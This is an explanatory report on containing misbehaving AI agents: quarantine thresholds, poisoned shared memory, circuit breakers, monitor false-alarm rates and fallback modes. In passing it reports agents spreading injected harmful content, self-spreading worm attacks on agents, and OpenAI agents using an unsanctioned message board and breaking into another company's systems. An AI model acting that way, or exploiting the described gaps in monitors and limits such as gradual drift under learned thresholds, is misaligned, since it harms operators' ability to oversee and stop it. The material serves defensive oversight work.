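Several research groups have built automatic defences for agents that work together. *BlindGuard* (2025) looks for agents that behave unusually, without needing labelled examples of attacks, and cuts their links in both directions. This is the simplest form of quarantine, and it works only if the software identifies every agent that is spreading the problem.

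Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *INFA-Guard* that containing the original attackers wasn't enough, because agents they had already persuaded kept spreading the harmful content. Their defence replaces the attackers and corrects the replies of the agents they have misled. After three rounds of conversation between agents using GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the share of agents giving wrong or harmful output from 67.5% to 2.1% for attacks through tools, from 38.3% to 6.1% for attacks through memory, and from 59.3% to 23.3% for misleading prompts on one set of questions. The defence has to observe at least one round before it can act, so it can't prevent the first agents from being misled.

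Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, went further and repaired the source. Their software traces a problem through messages, memory and tool results, corrects the earliest contaminated item and has the affected agents redo the steps that followed. They also tested a version that only cut the links. The percentages below show how often the whole group withstood the attack.

| Attack through | No defence | Links cut | Source repaired |
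|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Tools | 51.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Memory | 53.3% | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Cutting links achieved nearly four-fifths of the improvement in each case. This supports cutting first and repairing later, since a responder can cut a link before anyone understands the problem. Cutting links fell short of the full improvement partly because it also blocked useful messages. However, both INFA-Guard and PropGuard learned from simulated attacks, and both studies used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. Their results may not carry over to newer agents that can spend money or change files.

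### How much contact to block

A quarantine can halt a spreading problem without blocking every contact. If each affected agent affects R others on average, and the operator blocks a fraction q of the contacts, each affected agent will then affect:

R(1 − q)

The spread dies out when each affected agent affects fewer than one other on average, so the fraction of contacts blocked, q, must exceed 1 − 1/R. If each agent would affect three others without a quarantine (R = 3), the operator has to block more than two thirds of contacts. Blocking half leaves each agent affecting 1.5 others, so the spread still grows. Blocking 80% reduces this to 0.6, and one affected agent then leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 affected agents in total, counting itself.

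Quarantining agents sooner also limits the spread. In the model that Wu and colleagues adapted from epidemiology, R is the number of contacts an agent makes while affected, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the behaviour. If an affected agent messages another agent every two minutes for 20 minutes, and 30% of recipients adopt the behaviour, R is 10 × 0.3 = 3. Quarantining each affected agent after six minutes allows only three messages and reduces R to 0.9, as much as blocking 70% of its messages would.

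R could be much higher than 3. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks, projects values of 21 to 32 if each agent has five contacts per cycle of activity and operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. By the simple formula, operators would then have to block 95–97% of contacts. Even if they cleaned half of the infected agents every cycle, the study projects that 37–58% of all agents would be infected at any time. These figures come from a mathematical model, and nobody has observed an outbreak on that scale. But they suggest that cleaning agents one by one, while leaving the links between them open, might never end an outbreak.

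### Where the epidemic comparison fails

The formula treats all agents as equally connected. In practice, a coordinator may exchange messages with 30 agents that never contact each other. The average agent here has fewer than two contacts, but an affected coordinator could reach all 30. Blocking two thirds of the links at random would still leave the coordinator with about ten. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, cites earlier research on computer viruses, which found that the threshold for lasting infection falls towards zero in networks dominated by a few heavily connected members. The operator should therefore isolate the coordinator first, even if this blocks only a small share of the company's traffic.

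Shared memory is a more serious problem for the comparison. Shen and colleagues had three agents use one memory store that held both an outdated rule and its replacement. The first agent chose an action, and a second independently reviewed what the rules required. When the first chose the unsafe action, the reviewer did too in 341 of 354 runs. Contact between the two agents explained little of this agreement. Even when the first agent left no record of its decision, the reviewer agreed with it in 294 of 360 unsafe runs, because both had read the same outdated rule.

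Shen and colleagues reduced unsafe choices to zero by filtering out the outdated rule every time any agent read the memory store. But when they saved an agent's unsafe decision as a new note, the filter missed it because the note wasn't marked as outdated, and later agents chose the unsafe action in 72–83% of runs. The rate was 8–13% when the memory system automatically selected what to save, because it discarded most of the notes. An operator who quarantines a bad record therefore also has to find what agents wrote after reading it.

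Agents that run on the same flawed model can fail together without contact. If ten agents misread the same instruction, separating them doesn't stop any of them from misbehaving. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that shared causes can shift the threshold, and they leave open whether OpenAI's agents told one another about the unsanctioned message board they used in July 2026 or found it independently. When several agents misbehave at once and the logs show no path between them, the responder should suspect the model, the instructions or another common source, and stop every agent that uses it.

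A cleaned agent doesn't become immune, as many patients do after an infection. If the shop restarts its support agent while the bad note is still in shared memory, the agent may read it and go wrong again. The shop has to clean the shared memory before it restarts any agent that uses it.

### When to end a quarantine

A quarantined agent has had no chance to misbehave, so a day of quiet doesn't show that it is safe to release. The operator needs positive evidence on five points.

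To define the scope of an incident, the responder should be able to list the exposed agents and items and explain why the list stops there. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change through use, notes that recovery covers only the affected copies and summaries someone has found. It recommends recording what responders checked and what remains outside their control, and capturing this history before deleting anything so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence.

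Next, the operator must replace every credential the agent could have read, even if the logs show that the agent never used it. The refund agent may have left a copy of the key to the customer database in a file or message, and the logs can't rule that out.

Operators should then restore the agent's environment from a verified copy made before the earliest possible exposure. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes advice to keep unchangeable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. Otherwise, the agent might have altered the backup too.

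Rebuilding loses legitimate work saved since the backup, so an operator may prefer to remove only the bad memories. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 310 cases across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. When asked to clean a poisoned memory, the agents removed the harmful content and kept everything they needed in only 56.1% of cases. Most of the difficulty seems to be in finding the bad item. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting an item already known to be harmful restored clean behaviour in over 90% of the cases it had affected.

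Records of where each memory came from make the search easier. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent memory, compared seven ways of cleaning a poisoned store. It scored them from 0 to 1 on removing bad entries, keeping good ones and preventing the bad ones from returning. Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, at 0.64. Software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because plausible false statements contain little that looks suspicious. Since even the best method scored only 0.64, there is a good case for rebuilding rather than cleaning when the agent controls money.

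The operator must also restore the agent's files and memory to the same moment. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of how agents recover from saved states, describes an agent that checks a set of files after someone has cleaned them. If the operator then restores the uncleaned files but keeps the agent's later memory, the agent may release them as verified. Restoring several agents at once is harder. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that methods for rolling back a whole group consistently are largely missing. Until such methods exist, the shop should discard any approval that an exposed agent gave after 14:00 and repeat the check.

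Before releasing the agent from quarantine, the operator has to test the repaired controls. The shop can replay the hostile email with a fake payment tool, confirm that the new safeguard blocks the refund and check that quarantine still works. Wu and colleagues calculate that even 20 runs without a failure are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 13.9%. At that rate, an agent handling 1,000 requests a day could fail 139 times, so the shop needs either many more tests or a safeguard that works whatever the model produces.

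Finally, a named person should accept the remaining risk in writing. AWS recommends requiring several people to authorise a restoration, which makes a premature restart less likely. But one of them should be responsible for the decision and have the authority to keep the agent offline even if customers complain. The shop's record might state that an hour of memory logs is missing, that staff have replaced every key and that the agent may pay out no more than $200 a day until someone has reviewed its first week of refunds.

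## Circuit breakers that trip automatically

In the shop's refund incident, people spent 30 of the 32 minutes noticing the problem and deciding what to do. A circuit breaker can save most of that time by applying a rule that someone wrote in advance, such as "block the refund tool after 30 refunds in an hour". But the rule will sometimes cause a false trip, meaning it interrupts an agent that is behaving properly.

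### The three states of a software breaker

Michael Nygard, a software engineer, popularised circuit breakers for software in his book *Release It!*, as Fowler explains in *Circuit Breaker* (2014). When a service on another computer stops responding, the programs that call it are left waiting for replies, and they can run out of memory and fail too. A circuit breaker sits between the callers and the service, counts failed calls and, after too many, stops passing calls on. As in electrical wiring, the breaker is closed when it lets calls through and open when it blocks them.

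1. **Closed.** Calls go through. The breaker counts the failures within a set period, such as the last minute. If the count reaches the failure threshold, say five, the breaker opens.
2. **Open.** The breaker refuses every call immediately, which frees the callers and gives the service time to recover. After a waiting period, say 30 seconds, the breaker becomes half-open.
3. **Half-open.** The breaker lets through a few trial requests, say three. If they all succeed, it closes and sets the failure count back to zero. If one fails, it opens again and restarts the waiting period.

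Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* suggests lengthening the wait from seconds to minutes if the fault persists. Fowler notes that a breaker can trip on a failure rate, such as 50%, or use different thresholds for different errors. Both advise letting staff open or close a breaker by hand.

The term has two other meanings. Stock exchanges use it for rules that halt trading after a large fall in prices. In AI research, it can refer to a training method from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) that alters a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to prevent harmful output. The method changes the model before anyone uses it and doesn't stop a running system. The paper compares it with software that monitors the same representations and halts the model's output when it detects harm. This is closer to a circuit breaker for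 agents, though it doesn't block tool calls the model has already made.

### Adapting the breaker to an agent

Nygard's kind of breaker would not have tripped in the shop's incident, because the payment company accepted every wrong refund and so no call failed. In Fowler's simplest version, each successful call resets the failure count to zero, so a run of wrong refunds would have helped keep the breaker closed.

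The half-open state has the same weakness. A successful trial call is good evidence that a broken service has recovered, but a successful trial refund only confirms that the payment company's system is working. Suppose a breaker opened after ten refunds, waited ten minutes, let one trial refund through and closed again. An agent sending six wrong refunds a minute could still send more than 50 an hour. Waiting helps an overloaded server, but it doesn't correct an agent that has misread its instructions. If a breaker trips on suspected harm, a person should reset it and approve the trial calls.

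An agent's breaker also has to count different things:

```
when the agent requests a tool call:
    if state is OPEN:
        refuse the call
    else if the call is outside the task's permitted scope:
        refuse the call and trip
    else if any of these is true:
            spending today + cost of this call > spending limit
            calls in the last hour + 1 > rate limit
            identical calls in the last hour + 1 > repeat limit
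            refused calls in the last hour >= refusal limit
        refuse the call and trip
    else if state is HALF-OPEN:
        hold the call for a person
        if approved, count it and send it; if not, trip
    else:
        count the call and send it

to trip:
    set state to OPEN
    save the counts and recent calls, and alert a person

when a person resets the breaker:
    clear the hourly counts but keep today's spending
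    set state to HALF-OPEN
    set state to CLOSED after ten approved calls in a row
```

Here a tripped breaker only blocks further calls, though an operator could choose a milder or stronger response. The day's spending total carries over when the breaker is reset, so the agent does not get a fresh budget.

The breaker belongs in the tool gateway, where the agent can't edit the counts. If several copies of the agent share a limit, the gateway must check and update the count in one step. Otherwise, if $200 of the limit remains and ten copies each request a $40 payment at the same moment, each payment appears to be within the limit and the shop pays $400.

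| Quantity measured | Possible limit for the shop | What the limit catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $8,000 a day | Very large payments, or many small ones | Harm that costs no money, such as deleted files |
| Call rate | 30 refunds an hour | Sudden bursts | A few very large refunds |
| Repeated identical calls | Five an hour | An agent stuck in a loop | Loops in which each call differs slightly |
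| Refused actions | Ten an hour | Persistent attempts at things the agent may not do | Harm through permitted actions |
| Attempts to leave the permitted scope | One | A request for payroll files during a refund task | Harm within the permitted scope |

The call-rate limit would have worked best in the shop's incident. If the agent had paid 12 proper refunds in the previous hour, the breaker would have tripped after about 18 wrong ones, and the shop would have lost $720 instead of $8,280. That count includes refunds still being processed, because the gateway counts each refund when the agent sends it.

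TechTarget recommends similar limits on calls and on tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, to stop runaway loops. A limit that only slows the agent is weaker than a breaker. Three Dots Labs' *Circuit Breaker* distinguishes throttling, which sets rate limits before anything goes wrong, from a breaker, which reacts to a problem. If the shop only throttled refunds to 30 an hour, a misbehaving agent could issue 240 over an eight-hour night, while a breaker with the same limit would stop it at 30.

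### Fixed limits and learned limits

An operator can set each limit by hand or let software learn it from past activity. Microsoft favours learned limits for protecting services because they adjust to changing traffic. However, a learned limit may also adjust to an agent whose behaviour is slowly getting worse.

Suppose the shop's agent pays 100 refunds a day until a gradual fault makes the number grow by 3% a day. A learned rule trips when a day's refunds exceed the average of the previous 14 days by more than 50%. A fixed cap trips above 200 refunds a day.

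| Days since the fault began | Refunds that day | Average of previous 14 days | Learned limit | Fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 151 | 122 | 183 | 200 |
| 24 | 203 | 164 | 246 | 200 (trips) |
| 60, if nobody intervenes | 589 | 475 | 713 | 200 |

Each day's refunds are only about 24% above the recent average, so the learned rule never trips, even once the agent is paying nearly six times as many refunds as it did at the start.

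In one of Microsoft's examples, the software that sets the alert threshold learns to warn later. If a database overload passes without anyone adding capacity, the software raises the error rate that triggers the next alert. This avoids needless alerts about a database that can recover by itself, but for an agent it could mean that each incident nobody dealt with makes the next one harder to notice.

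Learned limits catch some problems that fixed ones miss. If the agent usually pays 20 refunds on a Sunday and one Sunday pays 150, a learned limit for Sundays would trip but the fixed cap of 200 would not. The shop can use both and have the breaker trip at whichever limit is lower. It can also calculate the learned limit from a period that staff have checked, and require someone to approve any change to it.

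Fixed limits go out of date too. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by representatives of US exchanges with advisers from trading firms, describes how this happened in the stock market. In 1988, exchanges set their first limit at a 250-point fall in the Dow Jones index, then equal to 12%. They later raised it to 350 points, but by the time the breaker first tripped, on 27 October 1997, prices had risen so much that the fall was only 4.54%. The exchanges switched to percentages and set the first limit at 10%. In May 2010, the index fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without tripping the breaker. The limit is now 7%, measured on the broader S&P 500.

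The shop would have a similar problem if its orders doubled, because a cap of 200 refunds might stop an agent that was working properly. The shop could instead cap refunds at a share of recent orders, as long as the agent can't create orders itself.

### How often a flagged run is really bad

Misbehaviour is so rare that even a good detector mostly flags agents that have done nothing wrong. Suppose an operator has 10,000 agent runs a day, of which one misbehaves. A detector catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. On an average day it flags 0.9 bad runs and 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 good ones. The chance that a flagged run is bad is therefore:

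0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

If checking each flagged run took five minutes, the operator would need more than eight hours of staff time a day to find at most one bad run. The share of flagged runs that are bad could be even lower. One laboratory disclosed six cases in 141,006 evaluations, and at that rate the share would be only about 0.4%.

Catching more bad runs hardly raises the chance that a flagged run is bad. A detector that caught every bad run but still flagged 1% of good runs would raise that chance only to 1%. Cutting false flags from 1% to 0.01% of good runs would raise it to about 47%.

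A second signal can have a similar effect. The operator might pair a detector that looks for unusual payments with one that checks each refund against the order record. If each catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, the pair's combined rates depend on how the operator combines the signals and whether their errors are independent.

| Rule for tripping | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged per day | Chance that a flagged run is bad |
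|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Both signals, with independent errors | 81% | 1 | 45% |
| Both signals, with related errors | 81% | 30 | 2.6% |
| Either signal, with independent errors | 99% | 199 | 0.5% |

The row for related errors assumes that the second detector also flags 30% of the good runs that the first one flags. This could happen if a product recall causes a rush of legitimate refunds and both detectors react to the rush. Two signals from the same log, or two checks by the same model, may add much less than they seem to. The operator can test for this by counting how many good runs both detectors flag.

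Requiring both signals also misses more bad runs, 19% instead of 10%. A reasonable compromise is to let one signal trigger a minor intervention, such as holding the next payment for approval, and require both before stopping the agent. Some limits don't need a second signal. If a payment would exceed a firm budget, the gateway should refuse it whether or not the agent is misbehaving.

### Evidence from stock-market halts

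A breaker can also change the behaviour it is supposed to limit, and the best evidence comes from stock markets. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when the index moved 7%. The index fell 7% on 4 January and again on 7 January.

On the Thursday, trading halted at about 9:42 and the market closed for the day at around 10:00, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*. The first halt lasted 15 minutes, so the second limit tripped only a few minutes after trading resumed. The government suspended the breaker that night, after just four days (Caixin, *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days*, 2016). A spokesman for the regulator said, "The negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect" (Lee and Shen,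 *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016).

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, offer an explanation called the magnet effect. In their model, investors can't sell their shares during a halt, so some sell early as prices near the limit, which pushes prices closer to it. Chen and colleagues then examined trading in S&P 500 futures, contracts that track the index, between 2013 and 2020. Price swings and trading both increased as the market approached a halt, according to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. This fits the model but doesn't prove it, because large falls can make markets more volatile even without a breaker.

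The US halts of March 2020 seem to show the opposite. The S&P 500 fell 7% and triggered a 15-minute halt on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. It fell further after each halt but never reached the next limit, at 13%. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed trading and that the 7% and 13% limits had not attracted prices towards them. WFE, an association of stock exchanges, also found that the halts had relieved pressure on the market.

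Both groups represent exchanges that run such breakers. March 2020 is a weak test of the magnet effect because traders had little time to react to an approaching limit. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, and the one on 16 March came after one second. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and that the market might have managed without them.

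The magnet effect depends on traders who know the limit and lose money if they can't trade. An agent that doesn't know its limits can't rush to act before reaching them. The effect might still appear in an agent that can see its remaining budget, or among staff who submit extra requests because they expect the agent to stop. Operators can reduce the risk by showing agents their limits only when the agents need them to plan their work.

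Setting two limits too close together can cause problems even when nobody anticipates a halt. China's limits were two percentage points apart, compared with six in the US, so the second could trip before anyone had learned much from the first. The shop could have the same problem if it set a warning at 24 refunds and a full stop at 30. At six refunds a minute, staff would have one minute to respond to the warning. If they need ten minutes, the warning has to come 60 refunds before the stop, or the breaker has to work without them.

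Another lesson is to measure harm as directly as possible. Chen advises regulators to look for signs of disorderly trading as well as falling prices. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly shows, in a model, that triggering a halt by volatility rather than by price level weakens the magnet effect. For the shop, the number of refunds that don't match an order is better evidence of misbehaviour than the total number of refunds, which also rises after a sale.

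Finally, every connected system has to receive the stop signal. In March 2020, the Chicago futures exchange CME wasn't connected to the data feeds that carried the halt signals. Its staff halted trading manually after hearing of each halt on a conference call, about a minute late. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. An agent that can pay through two companies needs one breaker that covers both. Otherwise, the agent may keep making payments through the second company while staff are still calling to block them.

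### Breakers that trip together

On 24 August 2015, many circuit breakers on individual US securities tripped. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) found that trading paused in 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds, which are investment funds whose shares trade like ordinary stocks. The quarter of funds that followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times more likely to pause than the quarter that followed it least. Their breakers tripped together largely because the same events affected them all.

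Some safeguards also set off others. S&P 500 futures had already fallen to their 5% limit before the market opened, according to *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a staff note from the SEC, the US financial regulator. New York Stock Exchange safeguards then delayed the opening of nearly half the securities the funds held. With those securities not trading, fund prices fell rapidly and set off many of the day's 1,278 halts, InvestmentNews reported in *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

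Agents can set off a similar chain. If the shop's order database slows down, a breaker may block access to it. The refund agent then can't check orders, so its calls fail and its own breaker trips. Customers write to the support agent instead, and it exceeds its rate limit. Staff get three alerts for one fault, and the support agent's alert may look the most urgent.

Shared causes also make the usual estimates misleading. If ten agents each have a false trip on 1% of days, independently of one another, at least one agent stops on about 10% of days, but the other nine usually keep working. If the false trips all have the same cause, all ten agents stop together on 1% of days. The staff who take over their work need to be able to cover for all ten at once.

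Operators can make such chains less likely by giving each service its own breaker. Microsoft warns that a single breaker covering several independent providers may block healthy ones when one fails. Alerts should also show which breaker tripped first, so that staff start with the database rather than the support agent.

### The surge when a breaker closes

Work accumulates while a breaker is open, and releasing it all at once can trip the breaker again. Suppose the shop receives 12 proper refund requests an hour and the breaker stays open for three hours. When it closes, 36 requests are waiting, more than the limit of 30 an hour. If the agent works through them immediately, the breaker trips again even though nothing is wrong.

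The shop can avoid this by releasing the backlog at 12 an hour alongside the new requests. This keeps the total at 24 an hour, which is under the limit, and clears the backlog in three hours. Raising the limit for the afternoon would be faster, but it would weaken the safeguard when staff are least sure that the agent is fixed.

Automatic retries make the surge worse. If 100 programs each retry every 30 seconds, the gateway has to refuse 12,000 calls in an hour, and a burst of calls may arrive the moment it reopens. Microsoft recommends that programs stop retrying when a breaker reports a lasting fault. Programs can also wait a random time before retrying so they don't all call at once.

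The US market offers some evidence for reopening slowly. After a halt, exchanges reopen each security with an auction. In March 2020, some exchanges could extend the auction for a fund if its price fell outside a set range. The MWCB Working Group found that funds with this safeguard were less likely to be paused again within 30 minutes than those without it.

A shop also has to check whether the blocked requests are still needed. A breaker can store them and replay them later, as Microsoft suggests, but a customer who waited three hours for a refund may have already phoned and received it from staff. The agent should look up each order again before paying, and the shop should delete any request the agent created while it was misbehaving.

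## Falling back safely when it is unclear what is wrong

An operator who receives an alert rarely knows at first what is wrong. The shop's agent may be paying refunds it shouldn't, or a product recall may have brought in a rush of honest claims. Someone has to decide what the agent may do while staff find out. They have several options between letting it run and shutting it down, and the milder ones can be worth using even on weak evidence.

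### Safe states

A safe state is the condition a system should be in after an interruption. A table saw is safe when it is off, but turning off a hospital ventilator could kill the patient. The refund agent's safe state might be that no new refunds go out, the order records match the refunds already sent, and new requests wait in a queue for staff. Killing the agent's process partway through an update could leave an order record incomplete, which would not meet those conditions.

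Engineers also have to decide what happens when a safeguard itself breaks. A fail-closed system blocks activity until the safeguard is working again, while a fail-open system lets activity continue. A bank vault stays locked if its electronic lock loses power, but an electrically locked fire exit should open, because trapping people is worse than letting a thief out. OpenAI's Control Room is fail-closed. A system can also use both designs for different actions. If the shop's tool gateway lost its list of permissions, it could block refunds but still allow order lookups.

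A fail-operational system keeps an essential function running after a fault, usually by switching to a spare or a simpler substitute. Aircraft flight controls need this because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Some AI services may need it too. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to send each urgent message to the right specialist. If the agent stops, a plain program could send every message to the doctor on duty. That would be less efficient, but no message would go unread. The substitute shouldn't share the agent's model, memory or credentials, or the same fault could disable both.

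### Seven levels of restriction

An operator can arrange the possible restrictions as a ladder, from full autonomy to termination.

| Mode | What the agent can still do | Cost if the agent was behaving properly | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Everything its task allows | None | Not needed |
| Narrower permissions | Its task, without certain tools, accounts or amounts | Staff handle the excluded requests | Restore the permissions |
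| Read-only | Look things up and draft changes | Changes wait, or staff make them | Restore write access and clear the backlog |
| Approval for each action | Whatever a person approves | Staff time and delays | Remove the approval step |
| Paused | Nothing, but it keeps its working state | The agent's whole service stops | Resume, after checking for expired sessions |
| Isolated | Nothing that reaches other systems | The service stops, and so may agents that depend on it | Reconnect after inspection |
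| Terminated | Nothing | The service stops and unsaved work is lost | Start a new run; the lost state is gone |

Operators can lift every restriction except termination without losing the agent's working state, but the effects of a delay may outlast the restriction. A customer who has waited two days for a refund may have gone elsewhere, and an order to sell shares may have expired.

Read-only mode suits an agent that might pay, delete or send something by mistake. It does not stop an agent from reading files it should not see, so narrower permissions are better if the suspected harm is a leak.

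Requiring approval for every action is only as safe as the checks people make before approving. Lasso Security, a vendor of AI security tools, cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts, and argues that this leads to "approval fatigue". Most of those requests were presumably legitimate, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better measure would be how many harmful requests users approve. But even careful reviewers can fall behind. If an agent makes 20 tool calls a minute and a person needs 15 seconds to check each one, the person can check only four of them in that time. Requiring approval only for payments, deletions and outgoing messages would leave more time to check each one.

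An operator can impose a restriction quickly and lift it gradually. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused inference for research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored a more limited way to run code fairly soon, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

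### When a restriction is worth its cost

Suppose a large company has an agent that pays suppliers, and a detector flags one of its runs. Let H be the harm a stop would avert if the agent is misbehaving, C the cost of a stop if it isn't, and p the probability that it is. Letting the agent continue costs pH on average, and stopping it costs (1 − p)C. The company should therefore stop the agent when:

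pH > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + H) > C, so the company should stop when:

p > C / (C + H)

If H is $2 million and C is $40,000, the threshold is 40,000 / 2,040,000, or about 2%, so the company should stop the agent even if it is 97% likely to be behaving properly.

Yet a flag from the detector in the circuit-breaker example was right only 0.9% of the time, which is too rarely to justify a full stop. Suppose the company also has a read-only mode, in which the agent can look up invoices and prepare payments but can't send them. This averts 80% of the harm, or $1.6 million. The other 20% comes from bank details that the agent could still leak. If the restriction proves needless, it costs $5,000 in staff time. Read-only mode is better than continuing when:

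p × $1,600,000 > (1 − p) × $5,000

This is true when p is above about 0.3%. Compared with read-only mode, a full stop would prevent the remaining $400,000 of harm but cost $35,000 more if it proved unnecessary, so it is better only when p is above 35,000 / 435,000, or about 8%.

| Probability of misbehaviour | Average cost of continuing | Average cost of read-only mode | Average cost of a full stop |
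|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **$2,000** | $5,395 | $39,960 |
| 0.9% | $18,000 | **$8,555** | $39,640 |
| 5% | $100,000 | **$24,750** | $38,000 |
| 45% | $900,000 | $182,750 | **$22,000** |

The lowest cost in each row is in bold. When the chance that a run is bad is 0.9%, a company with only a kill switch should let the agent continue and accept an average loss of $18,000. Read-only mode cuts that loss by more than half. The probability in the last row matches the chance that a run is bad when two independent detectors both flag it, so a second detector's flag could justify going from read-only mode to a full stop.

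### What the calculation leaves out

The company won't know these numbers precisely, but it may not need to. If p is 0.9%, read-only mode is worth its cost whenever H exceeds about $690,000. Staff can often judge whether the harm could be larger than that, even if they can't tell whether it would be $2 million or $5 million.

Operators should use the average harm, not the most likely harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the harm would be $100,000 and a 10% chance that it would be $19.1 million. The average is $2 million, which justifies read-only mode. An operator who used the most likely figure, $100,000, would let the agent continue.

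Averages are less useful for irreversible harm. The formula treats a $2 million loss that insurance will cover the same as one that would bankrupt the company, and it requires a dollar value for an injury. An operator can allow for this by setting H higher than the direct loss, or by restricting some actions, such as deletions, whatever the probability.

The formula also leaves out what the company could learn by waiting. Suppose a ten-minute check would show whether the agent is misbehaving, and the $2 million of harm would build up evenly over 200 minutes. Letting the agent run during the check could allow $100,000 of harm, or $900 on average if p is 0.9%. Using read-only mode during the check would cost about $430 on average, if its $5,000 cost also builds up evenly over that time. Both are far cheaper than the $8,555 for read-only mode without a check. However, if the agent could do all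 its harm in one action, the company should restrict it before checking.

Finally, the formula applies to one flag at a time. The detector in the circuit-breaker example flagged about 100 good runs a day, so at $5,000 each, needless restrictions would cost $500,000 a day. Read-only mode would still be worthwhile because it would avert an average of $1.44 million of harm a day, but the company would have a strong reason to buy a better detector.

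### Cases where stopping does damage

Stopping an agent when in doubt is reasonable if it answers questions or drafts documents, but it works less well when a half-finished task, or the last command the agent sent, can do harm on its own.

Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer accounts between two databases in batches of 1,000, and a monitor flags it during batch 40. An immediate stop would leave some of that batch in the old database, some in the new one and perhaps some in both. Each database can normally cancel its own unfinished changes, but it can't cancel changes the other has already saved. A safer fallback is to have ordinary program code finish or reverse the current batch, record where every account is, and then pause. If the agent has been corrupting the accounts, finishing the batch damages at most 1,000 more, so smaller batches make an orderly stop less risky.

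Stopping an agent that controls a physical process may not make that process safe. Suppose a food company lets an agent adjust the temperature of a freezer warehouse to save electricity, and the agent sets it to 8°C. Stopping the agent doesn't help, because the refrigeration system keeps following the last setting. Cutting the power would spoil the food too. The fallback has to stop the agent and also switch the freezer to a simple thermostat that the agent can't adjust, fixed at, say, −20°C.

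A fallback can also do harm if the system misjudges what has happened. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began pulling over out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. The next month, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that they would stay still after such a crash.

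Pulling over is often sensible after a minor side impact, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Here, though, the decision to pull over relied on the same software that had misread the first crash, and staying still would have been better. Stopping isn't always safe either, since a robotaxi shouldn't stay still on a railway crossing. The case therefore supports a narrower rule than "when in doubt, stop": a fallback that takes further action needs good evidence that the action is safe, preferably from a source other than the system that may have failed.

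The same caution applies to software. If an alert automatically starts a clean-up program that deletes files or reverses payments, the program is acting before anyone knows what went wrong.

### Undoing completed steps

A compensating action is a new action that offsets one already completed. Suppose an agent handling an order reserves the goods, charges the customer's card and is about to book a courier when the operator stops it. The compensating actions are to refund the charge and then release the goods. Database engineers call a sequence designed this way a saga. It works as follows:

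1. Before each step, the harness records what the agent is about to do and which action would offset it.
2. After the step, the harness records the result.
3. If the operator stops the agent and decides to undo its work, ordinary program code runs the compensating actions in reverse order.
4. If one fails, the code tries it again with the same reference number, to avoid a double refund. After several failures, it alerts a person.

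The stop may come after the harness records the start of a step but before it records the result. The code then has to check with the payment company whether the charge went through, because refunding a charge that never happened would create a new error.

Compensation rarely restores things exactly. A refund may not cover the customer's bank charges, and a correction can't make people forget the original email. Nothing can compensate for deleting the only copy of a file. Developers can limit the problem by putting the steps that are hardest to undo last. If the operator stops the agent before the courier collects the parcel, the code can undo the order. After collection, having staff complete the order is usually easier than undoing it.

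Staff should normally confirm that the agent's work was wrong before undoing it. If the shop automatically reversed 200 refunds after a false alarm, it would take money from 200 customers who were entitled to it. Holding further refunds for an hour would do much less damage and preserve the evidence.

### Rules that settle doubt in advance

People who need an agent's work have a reason to ask for one more check before anyone stops it. An operator can prevent a long argument by deciding beforehand what will happen if the evidence is still unclear by a set deadline.

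OpenAI introduced such a rule in August 2026. Its monitoring system scans models' internal activity during training and evaluation, and passes possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported the rule.

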